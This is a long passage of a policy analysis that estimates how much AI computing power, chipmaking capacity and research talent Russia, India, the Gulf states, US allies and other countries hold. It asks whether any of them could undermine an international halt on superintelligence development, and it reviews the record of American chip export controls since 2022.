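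Nobody has published a good count of Russia's chips. AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia's supercomputers for training AI predate the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The four largest that Yandex and Sber entered in the Top500 ranking held about 4,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, or roughly 1,400 H100e. But Russia must also have newer chips, or access to them abroad, because Sber trained GigaChat 3.5 Ultra in an 8-bit format that Nvidia first supported in the H100, which shipped after the embargo began. The most likely source is the grey market. IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* reports that grey-market imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. If 3,000 servers with eight H100s each arrived in 2024, they would have added 24,000 H100e. A reasonable estimate of the total is about 25,000 H100e,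 though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

Russia has few ways to add to that. In 2023 the Carnegie Endowment found that Russian factories could make microcontrollers and specialised military and industrial chips, but nothing to replace modern server processors. The Russian technology news site CNews (2026) reported that in October 2026 a government working group proposed allowing foreign AI chips in sensitive state systems because no Russian ones exist. Electricity is also scarce, and utilities around Moscow refuse to connect new data centres.

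Ukrainian drones made matters worse in October, when they hit Sber and Yandex sites that hold about 11% of Russia's data centre capacity. Repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The strikes are also the closest thing to a test of the treaty drafts' last resort, which is using force against data centres in a country outside the treaty. They did lasting damage inside a nuclear-armed state, but the companies restored most services within weeks. Ukraine was also already at war with Russia, so a coalition at peace would be taking a far greater risk.

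The Russian government's ambitions are modest by Chinese standards. CSIS cites a target of one exaflop (10¹⁸ operations a second) by 2030. That is the equivalent of 1,000 H100s if officials count the 16-bit operations common in AI training, or 15,000 to 30,000 if they count the 64-bit operations used in supercomputer rankings. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* describes an older plan for up to ten machines with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s each. The plan would have matched China's largest sites, but there is no sign that anyone built the machines. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) reports that a new law puts domestic models under state control. Charter97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026) reports that even the state oil company Rosneft objected to a proposed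 rule that only Russian firms may train models, on Russian data, calling it technically impossible.

Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, attributes Russia's weakness to politics, arguing that its best technology firms do better abroad because property rights at home are insecure. For example, Yandex's founder set up Nebius in the Netherlands, and it now sells AI computing power to Microsoft. This argument helps explain why Russia has no equivalent of OpenAI, but it is less useful for judging what a government could do in a crash programme. The Soviet Union built a successful nuclear programme despite weak property rights, although it could mine its own uranium.

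Suppose superintelligence needs a training run a thousand times larger than China's largest site could do in 100 days. Russia's 25,000 H100e would fall almost 5,000-fold short. If its hardware stayed the same and its algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year, Russia would need about 21 years to close the gap. It is unlikely to manage that rate alone. Even with 5% of the world's top AI researchers, which is probably generous, it would improve its algorithms by less than 6% a year and need about 150 years. No halt now under discussion therefore depends on Russia for technical reasons. Russia's absence is also unlikely to stop the United States from joining, because American opponents of a halt worry mainly about China.

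### India

India's government subsidises computing power but owns little of it. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in 2024, it covers part of the rent on chips that private companies own, and users pay less than a dollar an hour for each chip. In February 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 20,000 more chips on top of the 38,000 already on offer. The chips come from several makers and are spread across many providers, so nobody could easily use them all in one training run.

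The largest known allocation went to Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, which received 4,096 H100s for six months to train models from scratch. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists one of the resulting models, Sarvam 30B, among the notable open-weight releases of early 2026. The larger Sarvam model has 105 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as GigaChat 3.5 Ultra. At 30% of peak speed, Sarvam's chips could pass MIRI's ceiling in nine or ten days.

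India is starting from almost nothing in chipmaking. Tata is building the country's first large chip plant at Dholera, in Gujarat, with the Taiwanese firm PSMC. It will make chips of the 28-nanometre generation and older, which other countries first mass-produced around 2011. Other new plants package chips or memory made elsewhere. None of these plants would be able to make replacements for AI chips that failed during a halt.

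American companies plan to put far more computing power in India than its government can pay for. Google has committed $15 billion to a campus at Visakhapatnam that starts at around a gigawatt, and Microsoft has promised $17.5 billion by 2029. A gigawatt could power about 500,000 H100 equivalents, almost nine times as many chips as the IndiaAI Mission offers.

India could seize these sites if it held out, but it might not be able to use the chips in them. In 2022 Russia let its airlines keep more than 400 leased foreign aircraft, which went on flying without the makers' support. But an aircraft's owner can't disable it from abroad, whereas a cloud company can erase its control software and keys within hours, and Google's own chips depend on software that Google doesn't sell. Washington would also probably order American owners to shut down or remove their chips before a halt took effect,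 since members would have to account for every large cluster.

If India did get a working gigawatt site, the gain would be real but one-time. With all 58,000 subsidised chips in one run, constant hardware and algorithms improving 1.5-fold a year, India would need about 19 years to reach the same threshold. The seized site would cut that to about 13. However, India would need replacement chips from the coalition whose site it had taken, and the 1.5-fold rate is optimistic because most of India's best AI researchers work abroad. India would gain more from threatening seizure than from carrying it out. For instance, it could use the threat to demand that members keep the data centres open for permitted uses.

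India is more likely to follow China out of a halt than to lead others out. It signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit in 2023 and hosted the 2026 summit in Delhi, which put development and wide access ahead of restrictions. It is warier of binding rules. In December 2023 it was one of only four states, with Russia, Belarus and Mali, to vote against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons that only asked for a report. It also refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An Indian government would find it very hard to accept limits on AI that China, its larger neighbour, had rejected.

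### Iran and North Korea

Kiselev writes that sanctions gave Iran's technology companies a protected market in the 2010s, and that local versions of Amazon and Uber flourished until members of the elite expropriated them. Iran's strength is hacking. In 2018 American prosecutors charged nine Iranians with stealing research from 144 American universities, and Google reported in early 2025 that Iranian groups used its Gemini model more than any other state-backed hackers. Iran could also disrupt other countries' AI industries without building its own. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction but probably would not derail it.

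North Korea has money and experienced thieves. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. At $2.50 an hour, a typical price for an H100 that year, that sum would rent enough computing for about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice what the largest known Chinese site could do in 100 days. This would take about 68,000 chips for a year, and no provider could overlook a customer that large. Smaller runs are easier to hide. A thousand H100s could reach MIRI's ceiling in 39 days for about $2.3 million, which a front company could spend without attracting much notice.

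During a halt, members would monitor their large clusters and stop renting to outsiders who broke the rules. A North Korean front company would then need a provider in a country that had not joined, and among those countries only China would have large clusters to rent out.

### Open weights, Chinese chips and stolen models

The cheapest shortcut for these countries is to download a Chinese model, as Russian companies do every day. A state that does this avoids paying for the original training run and can always keep up with the latest download, but it needs its own chips and researchers to get ahead of it. If China joined a halt, the best model available to download would be no better than it was on the day the halt began. If China stayed out and its companies kept publishing models, every other holdout would get a better starting point several times a year.

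China's joining a halt would not remove the risk from open-weight models that people have already downloaded. If a few weeks of further training with some clever method could turn today's models into something catastrophic, then Russia, the Indian company Sarvam or a university could do it with a thousand chips. MIRI's draft agreement caps post-training at 10²³ FLOP for this reason, but the cap would not bind countries that hadn't joined. Nobody has shown that so little training would be enough, but if it is, a halt would not be safe whichever countries joined.

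Chinese chips would matter more for a state that wanted to build better models than the ones it had downloaded. CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* describes a severe chip shortage among Russian companies and compares Chinese replacements. Gref visited China in May 2026 to discuss access to the best ones, but the talks were inconclusive, according to a source cited in AsiaOne. China can't make enough for its own laboratories, so Beijing has little reason to export many. But a twentieth of Huawei's 2026 output would be 44,000 H100e, which would more than double Russia's stock if the estimate of 25,000 is about right. If China joined a halt, inspectors would count those chips as they left the factory.

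Russia could get round the shortage by using third countries. A new decree lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. In October, Freedom Holding of Kazakhstan said it was ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia B300 chips, equivalent to perhaps 6,000 H100s, which could reach MIRI's ceiling in about a week. Its owner, Timur Turlov, has cut his business ties with Russia, and there is no evidence that Russians will use the servers. Kazakhstan has joined both the American-led Pax Silica grouping and its Chinese-led rival, WAICO, as RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains. Washington is now hinting that Kazakhstan may have to choose, according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*. Under a halt without China, many such countries could turn to China as a second supplier.

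Of these measures, stealing models depends least on China, at least at the start. A model with a trillion parameters fits into roughly a terabyte, and a RAND study in 2024 listed 38 ways to steal one. North Korea has already placed people in remote jobs at Western technology companies under false names, and Amazon said in 2025 that it had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants. The best American models are perhaps a year or more ahead of Russia's. By the conversion used for benchmark lags, a fourteen-month lag is about an eightfold gap in effective compute. A successful theft could save a slow-growing holdout the five years it would need to close that gap.

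Stealing a model would not help the thief grow any faster afterwards. A halt would also limit what there was to steal, because members' laboratories would stop making stronger models. After a few years, the only newer models worth stealing would be in China, if it had stayed out, or held by a member that was cheating.

### If training keeps getting cheaper

Critics of a halt can object that all this is temporary. If algorithmic progress continues, dozens of states might be able to do within a decade what only two can do now. China would then be the first of many countries whose participation a halt would need, and signing it up would achieve little.

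Yandex's new model is good evidence that the compute needed for a given level of capability is falling. Alibaba trained Qwen3, the basis of Yandex's previous model, on 36 trillion tokens with 22 billion active parameters, which comes to nearly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About a year and a half later, Yandex used a fifteenth as much compute to train a model that beats its previous one on mathematics, long documents and Russian facts, though it does worse on English trivia. If the compute needed to reach superintelligence fell threefold every year, a training run that needs 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP today would need 5 × 10²⁴ in ten years. Sarvam could do that in seven weeks on the chips it has already used.

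But the compute needed for a training run falls because researchers improve the algorithms, and most of the best researchers work in the United States and China. The table uses the earlier estimates of how fast different groups could improve algorithms to show how long the same run would then take on Russia's 25,000 H100e at 30% of peak speed.

| Who continues the research | Yearly gain in efficiency | Run needed after ten years | Time on 25,000 H100e |
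|---|---|---|---|
| The whole world, as now | 3-fold | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 days |
| China alone, higher estimate | 2-fold | 3 × 10²⁶ | 15 months |
| China alone, lower estimate | 1.6-fold | 3 × 10²⁷ | 12 years |
| One state with 5% of top researchers | 1.06-fold | 2 × 10²⁹ | Over 700 years |

The critics' forecast is right for a world without a halt, and partly right if China stays outside the halt and publishes its methods. In that case, with constant hardware, China would reach the threshold in 10 to 15 years, and Russia could follow two to four years later by copying those methods. China would then be the first of several pivots, but the others would get there because of Chinese research. A coalition that tried to contain China by denying it chips would also have to watch a growing number of other states, because each published improvement would make the threshold easier for all of them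 to reach.

If China joined the halt, few other countries could threaten it. Even if Russia improved its algorithms by 20% a year, more than three times the rate its share of researchers suggests, it would need about 46 years, assuming people do most of the research. If downloaded models could do nine-tenths of AI research, they would speed up Russia's progress tenfold from that slower rate, and it would need about 15 years. But if experiments on scarce chips took up a third of research time, the speed-up could not exceed threefold and Russia would still need about half a century. So even with China in it, a long halt would be vulnerable to weak states if AI systems that anyone can already download turn out to be good at research that needs few experiments.

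## The United States, its allies and the Gulf states on the same measures

The United States could build superintelligence sooner than China, so no halt could last without American participation. The allied and Gulf states that host much of the remaining AI computing power are far less able to build it. They depend on American chips, and American companies run some of their largest data centers. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea matter more as suppliers than as builders, because they sell the chipmaking machines, materials and memory that a holdout would need.

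### The United States as the first technical pivot

The United States has 72% of AI compute, or roughly 14 million H100e if that share applies to the world's stock at the end of 2025. That is seven times what China holds. American companies have made every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023, and they also carry out larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released two months later, took 1.5 × 10²⁵. Both estimates are speculative, but the first is more than thirty times the second. Grok 4 still scored only two points higher on the index, well within the margin of error.

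The threshold used for Russia and India was a training run a thousand times larger than China's largest known site could do in 100 days. SpaceX's Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100e, falls short of it by a factor of only about 110. If American hardware doubled each year and algorithms improved 1.5-fold each year, close to what the American share of top researchers would produce by itself, the United States would reach the threshold in 4.3 years. China, growing equally fast, would need 6.3 years. On these assumptions, a five-year halt would work without China but not without the United States.

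The rest of the world could cut off most of the United States' supply of new AI chips. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from a company that sells supply-chain data, estimates that Taiwan made about 90% of leading-edge AI chips in 2025, South Korea 6% and the United States 3%. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* also stresses that American dominance in AI chips rests on foreign manufacturers, some of them the only source of what they sell. But a boycott would not affect the chips already installed, and with those the United States would reach the threshold before a twenty-year halt ended. With no new hardware, Colossus 2 would reach it in about 12 years, and a quarter of the national chip stock would reach it in about nine if engineers could join it into one run. China would need 17 years under the same conditions.

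Other governments' decisions to halt also depend more on the United States than on any other country. Under the rule in the game-theory section, a government halts only if it thinks it likely enough that everyone else will refrain. If China stayed out, other governments might still believe that it was too slow to build superintelligence, or that they could stop it. They could believe neither of the United States, because its leading laboratories openly aim for superintelligence.

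Calling China "the" holdout therefore assumes that the United States would agree to a halt, and nothing in the talks of 2026 justifies that assumption. A halt needs American agreement first, and it makes sense only after that to ask whether China's refusal would make it fail.

### Whose chips are they?

According to Epoch AI's customs data, 18% of AI compute is outside the United States and China. That could be 3.6 million H100e, nearly twice the Chinese stock, but the figure counts compute by location rather than by owner. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies own just over 5%. The remaining 24% includes every other owner, some of them American, such as xAI, so governments and companies outside the two countries own well under a quarter of the total.

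Location and control differ most in the Gulf. In May 2025 Washington and Abu Dhabi announced a five-gigawatt AI campus under a new agreement between the two governments, the largest such project outside the United States. Its first part, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, and in late October 2026 the first 200 megawatts were still due by the end of the year. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president, controls G42.

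Saudi Arabia's counterpart is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. In October 2026 Humain announced plans for about 27,000 Nvidia chips and up to 84 megawatts, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If the chips are Blackwells, at about 2.5 H100e each, they equal about 68,000 H100e. At the same computing power per megawatt, the first phase of Stargate UAE would hold about 160,000 H100e, more than any known Chinese site, and the full gigawatt would hold about 800,000.

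Neither state has models to match. Abu Dhabi's Falcon series, from a state research institute, was well known in 2023 but has since fallen far behind. K2 Think, which an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released in 2025, was made by further training Alibaba's Qwen. Humain's Allam is an Arabic model, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

The US government decides how many chips the Gulf states get. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 GB300 chips to G42 and to Humain in November 2025, and relaxed its restrictions on the UAE in July 2026. Humain had said it wanted 600,000 chips. Members of Congress are now trying to add tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill.

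### France and the other allies

France has the strongest independent AI developer in this group, the Paris company Mistral. It previewed its trillion-parameter Large 4 in early October 2026 and released improved weights on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). According to *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'* (Franzen, 2026), Mistral trained the model from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Grace Blackwell chips, or about 10,000 H100e, in its own European data centres. At 30% of peak speed, the run would have passed the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty on the fourth day and finished at around 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

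Mistral Large 4 is about as good as the best Chinese open-weight models. In blind comparisons that Mistral published, graders preferred its code to that of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 64% of the time, but to Claude Opus 5.5's only 22% of the time. Mistral also reports a score of 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a point ahead of GLM-5.3, but its chart leaves out Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 65.7%. Still, about 300 researchers with a modest cluster came close to the Chinese laboratories, probably in part because those laboratories publish so much.

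Mistral owns more of its hardware than the Gulf companies do, but all the important chips are American. In March it borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips (Laurent, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*, 2026). If those are Blackwells too, they equal about 35,000 H100e, more than the estimate for all of Russia. Mistral is aiming for up to a gigawatt of capacity by 2030, though Stanciuc (2026) found in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* that almost none of it existed in August. Microsoft has promised to use part of this capacity under a contract worth billions of dollars (La Clé Publique, *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne*, 2026).

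France would need about 20 years to reach the threshold with those 13,800 chips if its algorithms improved 50% a year. It could not keep up that pace alone. All of Europe employed about a tenth of the top researchers in 2019, which implies that France's algorithms would improve 12% a year and that it would need more than 70 years.

The other allies have less to work with, at least under their own control.

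| | Best-known models | Known compute and owner | American lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Gemini, partly the work of Google DeepMind in London | Isambard-AI, about 5,400 H100e, publicly funded | Google owns the laboratory and the weights |
| South Korea | A.X K1 (SK Telecom), K-Exaone (LG) | 260,000 chips that Nvidia promised the state and four company groups in 2025 | Nvidia chips, American tools in Korean factories, US troops |
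| Japan | PLaMo (Preferred Networks) | More than 10,000 Nvidia chips at SoftBank in 2025 | Nvidia chips, the security treaty |
| Israel | Jamba (AI21 Labs) | About 4,000 Nvidia chips at a site that the Dutch company Nebius runs | Nvidia chips, military aid |
| Canada | Command A (Cohere) | No very large cluster known; 3.6 gigawatts announced | Nvidia chips, American cloud companies |

Epoch AI lists the Gemini models as both American and British, so some of the people who build frontier models already live in London. If the United States joined a halt and Britain did not, those people could go on working, but Google would have to withhold the weights and the chips. Israel is in a similar position on a smaller scale, because Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024 to build superintelligence, divides its staff between California and Tel Aviv. Japan was once a leader in scientific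 supercomputing, but by May 2025 it played only a marginal part in AI clusters, as did Germany and France, according to Epoch AI.

These countries could do no more together than all states other than the United States and China, including India and Russia, which employed about a quarter of the top researchers in 2025. If all those researchers worked on one project with a finished Stargate UAE, their algorithms would improve about 1.3-fold a year. They would reach the threshold in 18 years, shortly before a twenty-year halt ended.

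### Suppliers

Some of these countries could undermine a halt far more by selling chipmaking equipment, materials and memory than by building superintelligence themselves. China's chip industry relies on lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Japanese companies dominate the light-sensitive coatings that chip factories use and sell many of the machines that apply them.

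The forecasts for China's chip industry give a rough estimate of how much time each defection would save China. If foreign memory raised Huawei's yearly output from 1 million H100e to 11 million, China would close a thousandfold gap in a little over eight years instead of 14. South Korea could save China about six years by selling it memory, while South Korea's own laboratories, working alone, would need more than a century to close the gap. Dutch and Japanese spare parts could save China about nine years if Chinese chip production would collapse without them.

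A halt would also increase the temptation to sell to China. Frontier laboratories buy a large share of the best memory and chipmaking tools, and they would stop expanding when the halt began. If China stayed out, it would be the most eager buyer left. Members would still need chips to run existing models, but the South Korean and Dutch governments would face regular lobbying from their largest exporters. ASML also has a financial interest in the outcome, because it led a €1.7 billion investment in Mistral in 2025 and has since agreed to buy some of the computing power that Mistral plans to build.

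The United States also has strong leverage over its allies, because ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego and Korean memory factories rely on American equipment. This leverage can help enforce a halt only if the United States takes part. Its allies also have reasons to depend on it less. Earlier in 2026, after someone found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, an export-control order shut the model off for all users days after launch. Rhodium Group describes a backlash among middle powers, which now worry that the United States could cut off their access at will.

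### The haven problem

If one state with large data centres stayed out, a laboratory in a member state could move some or all of its work there. Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that people can use AI chips remotely, so a company can put its data centre in one country and its engineers in another. MIRI's draft treaty would require members to forbid their citizens to help outsiders, but a state outside the treaty would have no reason to hand over engineers it had just hired. Many would have another country to go to, since most top researchers in the United States took their first degrees abroad.

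Chips are harder to move, especially in large numbers. Mistral's 4,000 training chips would fill 56 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. One large cargo aircraft could carry those racks, which weigh about 75 tonnes, and the cluster would pass MIRI's ceiling after four days of running. A gigawatt cluster would need about 4,400 racks weighing 6,000 tonnes, and a gigawatt of spare electricity at its destination. Nobody could move that unnoticed. Unless superintelligence turns out to need very little compute, the only dangerous haven is a country that already has the chips when the halt begins.

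Few countries have large AI data centers in 2026, but the number is growing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario that urges Europe to build more, counts nearly 24 gigawatts of announced projects in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. It puts Europe's capacity at about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031, with 37% of that in France. Developers will probably cancel or delay many of these projects. Even so, a halt that began in 2031 would need the agreement of perhaps eight more governments than one that began in 2027.

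A haven would need research as well as chips. With a gigawatt site and a tenth of the world's top researchers, a haven working alone would take about 46 years to reach the threshold. A Chinese refusal would make every other refusal more dangerous. If China also stayed out and kept publishing its methods, the haven could improve its algorithms 1.5-fold a year, the pace assumed for China. It would then reach the threshold in a little over 12 years, provided it could replace chips as they failed. That is sooner than China would reach it with its present largest site.

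### Could the Gulf states refuse a joint US–Chinese demand?

The UAE is the most plausible haven, since it has money, energy and soon a very large cluster. It probably could not hold out for long against Washington and Beijing together. The United States supplies its chips, and American companies will hold the software and access keys. China is the only other possible supplier of AI chips and buys a great deal of Gulf oil. When the UAE had to choose between the two, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

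The UAE also needs protection from Iran. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and six months later Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal. The Stargate site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. The UAE relies on those troops for defence against Iranian missiles, so it would find it hard to defy the US president over the data centre.

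The campus's new design and the Gulf's investments in AI weaken this conclusion. Emirati officials are revising the campus into a network of sites across the country, with air defences and some facilities underground or inside mountains. The design is meant to protect the campus from Iran, but it would also make it harder for a coalition to inspect or destroy. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that regional funds were discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A halt would wipe out much of the value of such a stake. Rhodium Group warns Washington against assuming that governments will readily trade sovereignty for American technology.

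The Gulf states are more likely to negotiate over terms than to refuse a halt. The UAE government plans to put AI agents into half of its work within two years, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, hopes to sell AI services abroad. A halt would allow both with existing models. Keeping the data centres open for such uses, with inspectors inside, would probably be enough to win the Gulf states' agreement. If China stayed out, they could ask for more by threatening to buy chips from Huawei. That threat would be limited while China is short of chips itself. A twentieth of Huawei's 2026 output would fill about a quarter of the first phase of Stargate UAE.

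### All the states compared

The first ranking below is by how close each state could come to superintelligence if it alone stayed out of the halt and nobody supplied it. The second is by how much it could add to another holdout's capacity. The order in the first ranking is a judgement from third place down, because none of those states alone would threaten even a twenty-year halt unless the threshold is far lower than assumed here. The table leaves out Taiwan, which would rank at or near the top as a supplier.

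| State | Rank as technical pivot | Rank as supplier |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1: largest sites and about 14 million H100e | 1: designs most AI chips and owns most cloud capacity |
| China | 2: most top researchers, nearly 2 million H100e, its own chip industry | 5: open-weight models and methods; few chips to spare |
| South Korea | 3: makes both logic chips and advanced memory, with foreign tools | 2: memory, China's scarcest part |
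| France | 4: trained a trillion-parameter model on its own cluster | 8: open-weight models |
| United Kingdom | 5: frontier researchers, few chips of its own | 10: processor designs |
| Japan | 6: strong chip industry, small models | 4: coatings and chipmaking tools |
| Russia | 7: trains its own models; hard to coerce | 11=: short of everything itself |
| UAE | 8: very large site, few researchers, American operators | 6: data centres to rent |
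| Canada | 9: one established model company, little compute yet | 11=: little that others lack |
| India | 10: about 58,000 subsidised chips; best researchers abroad | 11=: makes no AI chips |
| Israel | 11: skilled engineers, small clusters | 9: networking technology for data centres |
| Saudi Arabia | 12: like the UAE, but with less built | 7: data centres to rent |
| Netherlands | 13: no leading model or large cluster | 3: the only EUV machines, and parts for older ones |
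| Iran | 14: no known model near the frontier | 11=: nothing to sell |
| North Korea | 15: no known models, very few chips | 11=: at most, stolen models |

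## The record of export controls: could they hold China back without its consent?

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to limit China's computing power without China's consent, much as a coalition would try to limit a holdout's. The controls have probably set Chinese AI back by a few months to two years, but they have not capped its progress. Chinese models have stayed about seven or eight months behind American ones with a small fraction of the chips, partly by copying the American models. A halt would remove much of what China copies, and nobody knows how fast Chinese AI would advance without it.

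### The rules since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes American export controls. Its AI rules have changed almost every year, and most left a way to get around them.

| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, and limits on chipmaking tools | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the banned chips but exchanged data more slowly |
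| October 2023 | Ban extended to the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designed the much slower H20 |
| December 2024 | Ban on high-bandwidth memory | Samsung shipped 7 million stacks before enforcement began |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | The Trump administration refused to enforce it from May 2025 |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement that stopped H20 sales | Washington relented in July, and Chinese regulators then stopped firms from buying the chip |
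| December 2025 to January 2026 | Approval of H200 sales, case by case | Beijing restricted purchases, and Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026 |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for large-scale remote access | Existing providers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence |

A ban on sales does not remove chips that have already been delivered. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in late 2024, a year after the United States banned sales of that chip to China.

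Allowing H200 sales to China was the largest step back in the controls. McGuire calculates that the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could legally sell there. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026, then stopped without saying why. At an assumed $27,000 each, that would be about 90,000 chips, with slightly more computing power than Huawei's whole Horinger site.

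BIS (2026) presents its November rule on remote access as a way to stop firms from getting round the chip bans by using data centres in third countries. It says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so the Treasury, which leads the AI talks with Beijing, now also shapes the controls.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100e. The rule treats sites that work as one as a single data centre, and it also applies when an owner abroad starts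 using existing chips to give these companies that much processing performance. A coalition would need the same power over chips that had already left its territory.

The threshold is low enough to rule out frontier training but too high to enforce a halt. A Chinese company renting just under 750 H100e would exceed MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 51 days at 30% of peak speed.

The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American. It repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the category that covered the weights of advanced AI models.

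Congress has not yet passed any chip law of its own in this dispute, but it is close. On 3 December 2026 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the plan needed, and Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the three bills:

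- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block other licences.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking tools by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar rules, and require American permission to service restricted machines in China.

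In July, Beijing denounced the planned US chip curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

### Fewer chips, the same lag

China's share of the world's AI computing power has fallen since the controls began. McGuire notes that Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue there before 2022. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies legally owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, and smuggled chips brought the share to nearly 10%. Huawei has replaced Nvidia as the main supplier. It should make the equivalent of about 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, while Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. However, as of October 2025, every Huawei AI chip that outside analysts were known to have taken apart contained Taiwanese dies and South Korean memory, so some of the chips that replaced Nvidia's still depended on foreign parts.

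The capability lag hardly moved. It averaged seven months from 2023 to late 2025, and CAISI's estimate for April 2026 was eight.

We can't observe what would have happened without the controls, so we can't say with confidence that they reduced China's computing power, or that computing power turned out not to matter much. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first rule, and American companies then began spending on a scale that would have reduced China's share of computing power whatever Washington did. McGuire reports that American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. He thinks this is mainly because Chinese firms cannot get chips, but they also have less money to spend.

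Beijing's own decisions make the effect of export controls even harder to judge. Chinese regulators blocked purchases of the H20 and restricted the H200, so China turned down some of the chips it lacks. Huawei's rise also has older causes, including China's first state chip fund in 2014 and Washington's decision in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories.

Most importantly, the controls leaked. The years since 2022 show what happens when a determined country faces partial controls with long gaps, and a coalition enforcing a halt would presumably try to do better. Even so, the restrictions have hurt China. DeepSeek has said repeatedly that its biggest constraint is computing power, and it said so even when its models were doing well and it had less reason to blame its chips.

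### How a follower keeps up with a fraction of the chips

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that a 16-fold American lead in training compute corresponds to a Chinese lag of only 6.5 months. At sixfold growth a year, training compute grows 2.6-fold in that time, so something makes up for the remaining factor of about six.

Part of the American lead in chips may come from how chips are counted. The five largest American owners have about 14 times as many chips as all Chinese companies legally own. Adding smuggled chips and the roughly 1 million H100 equivalents that China rents lowers the ratio to about five.

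Chinese laboratories also build on published methods, including some that American companies paid to discover. Even when a company keeps its method secret, its results show competitors which direction works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before it answers, and kept the training method secret. DeepSeek matched it four months later with R1 and published its own method.

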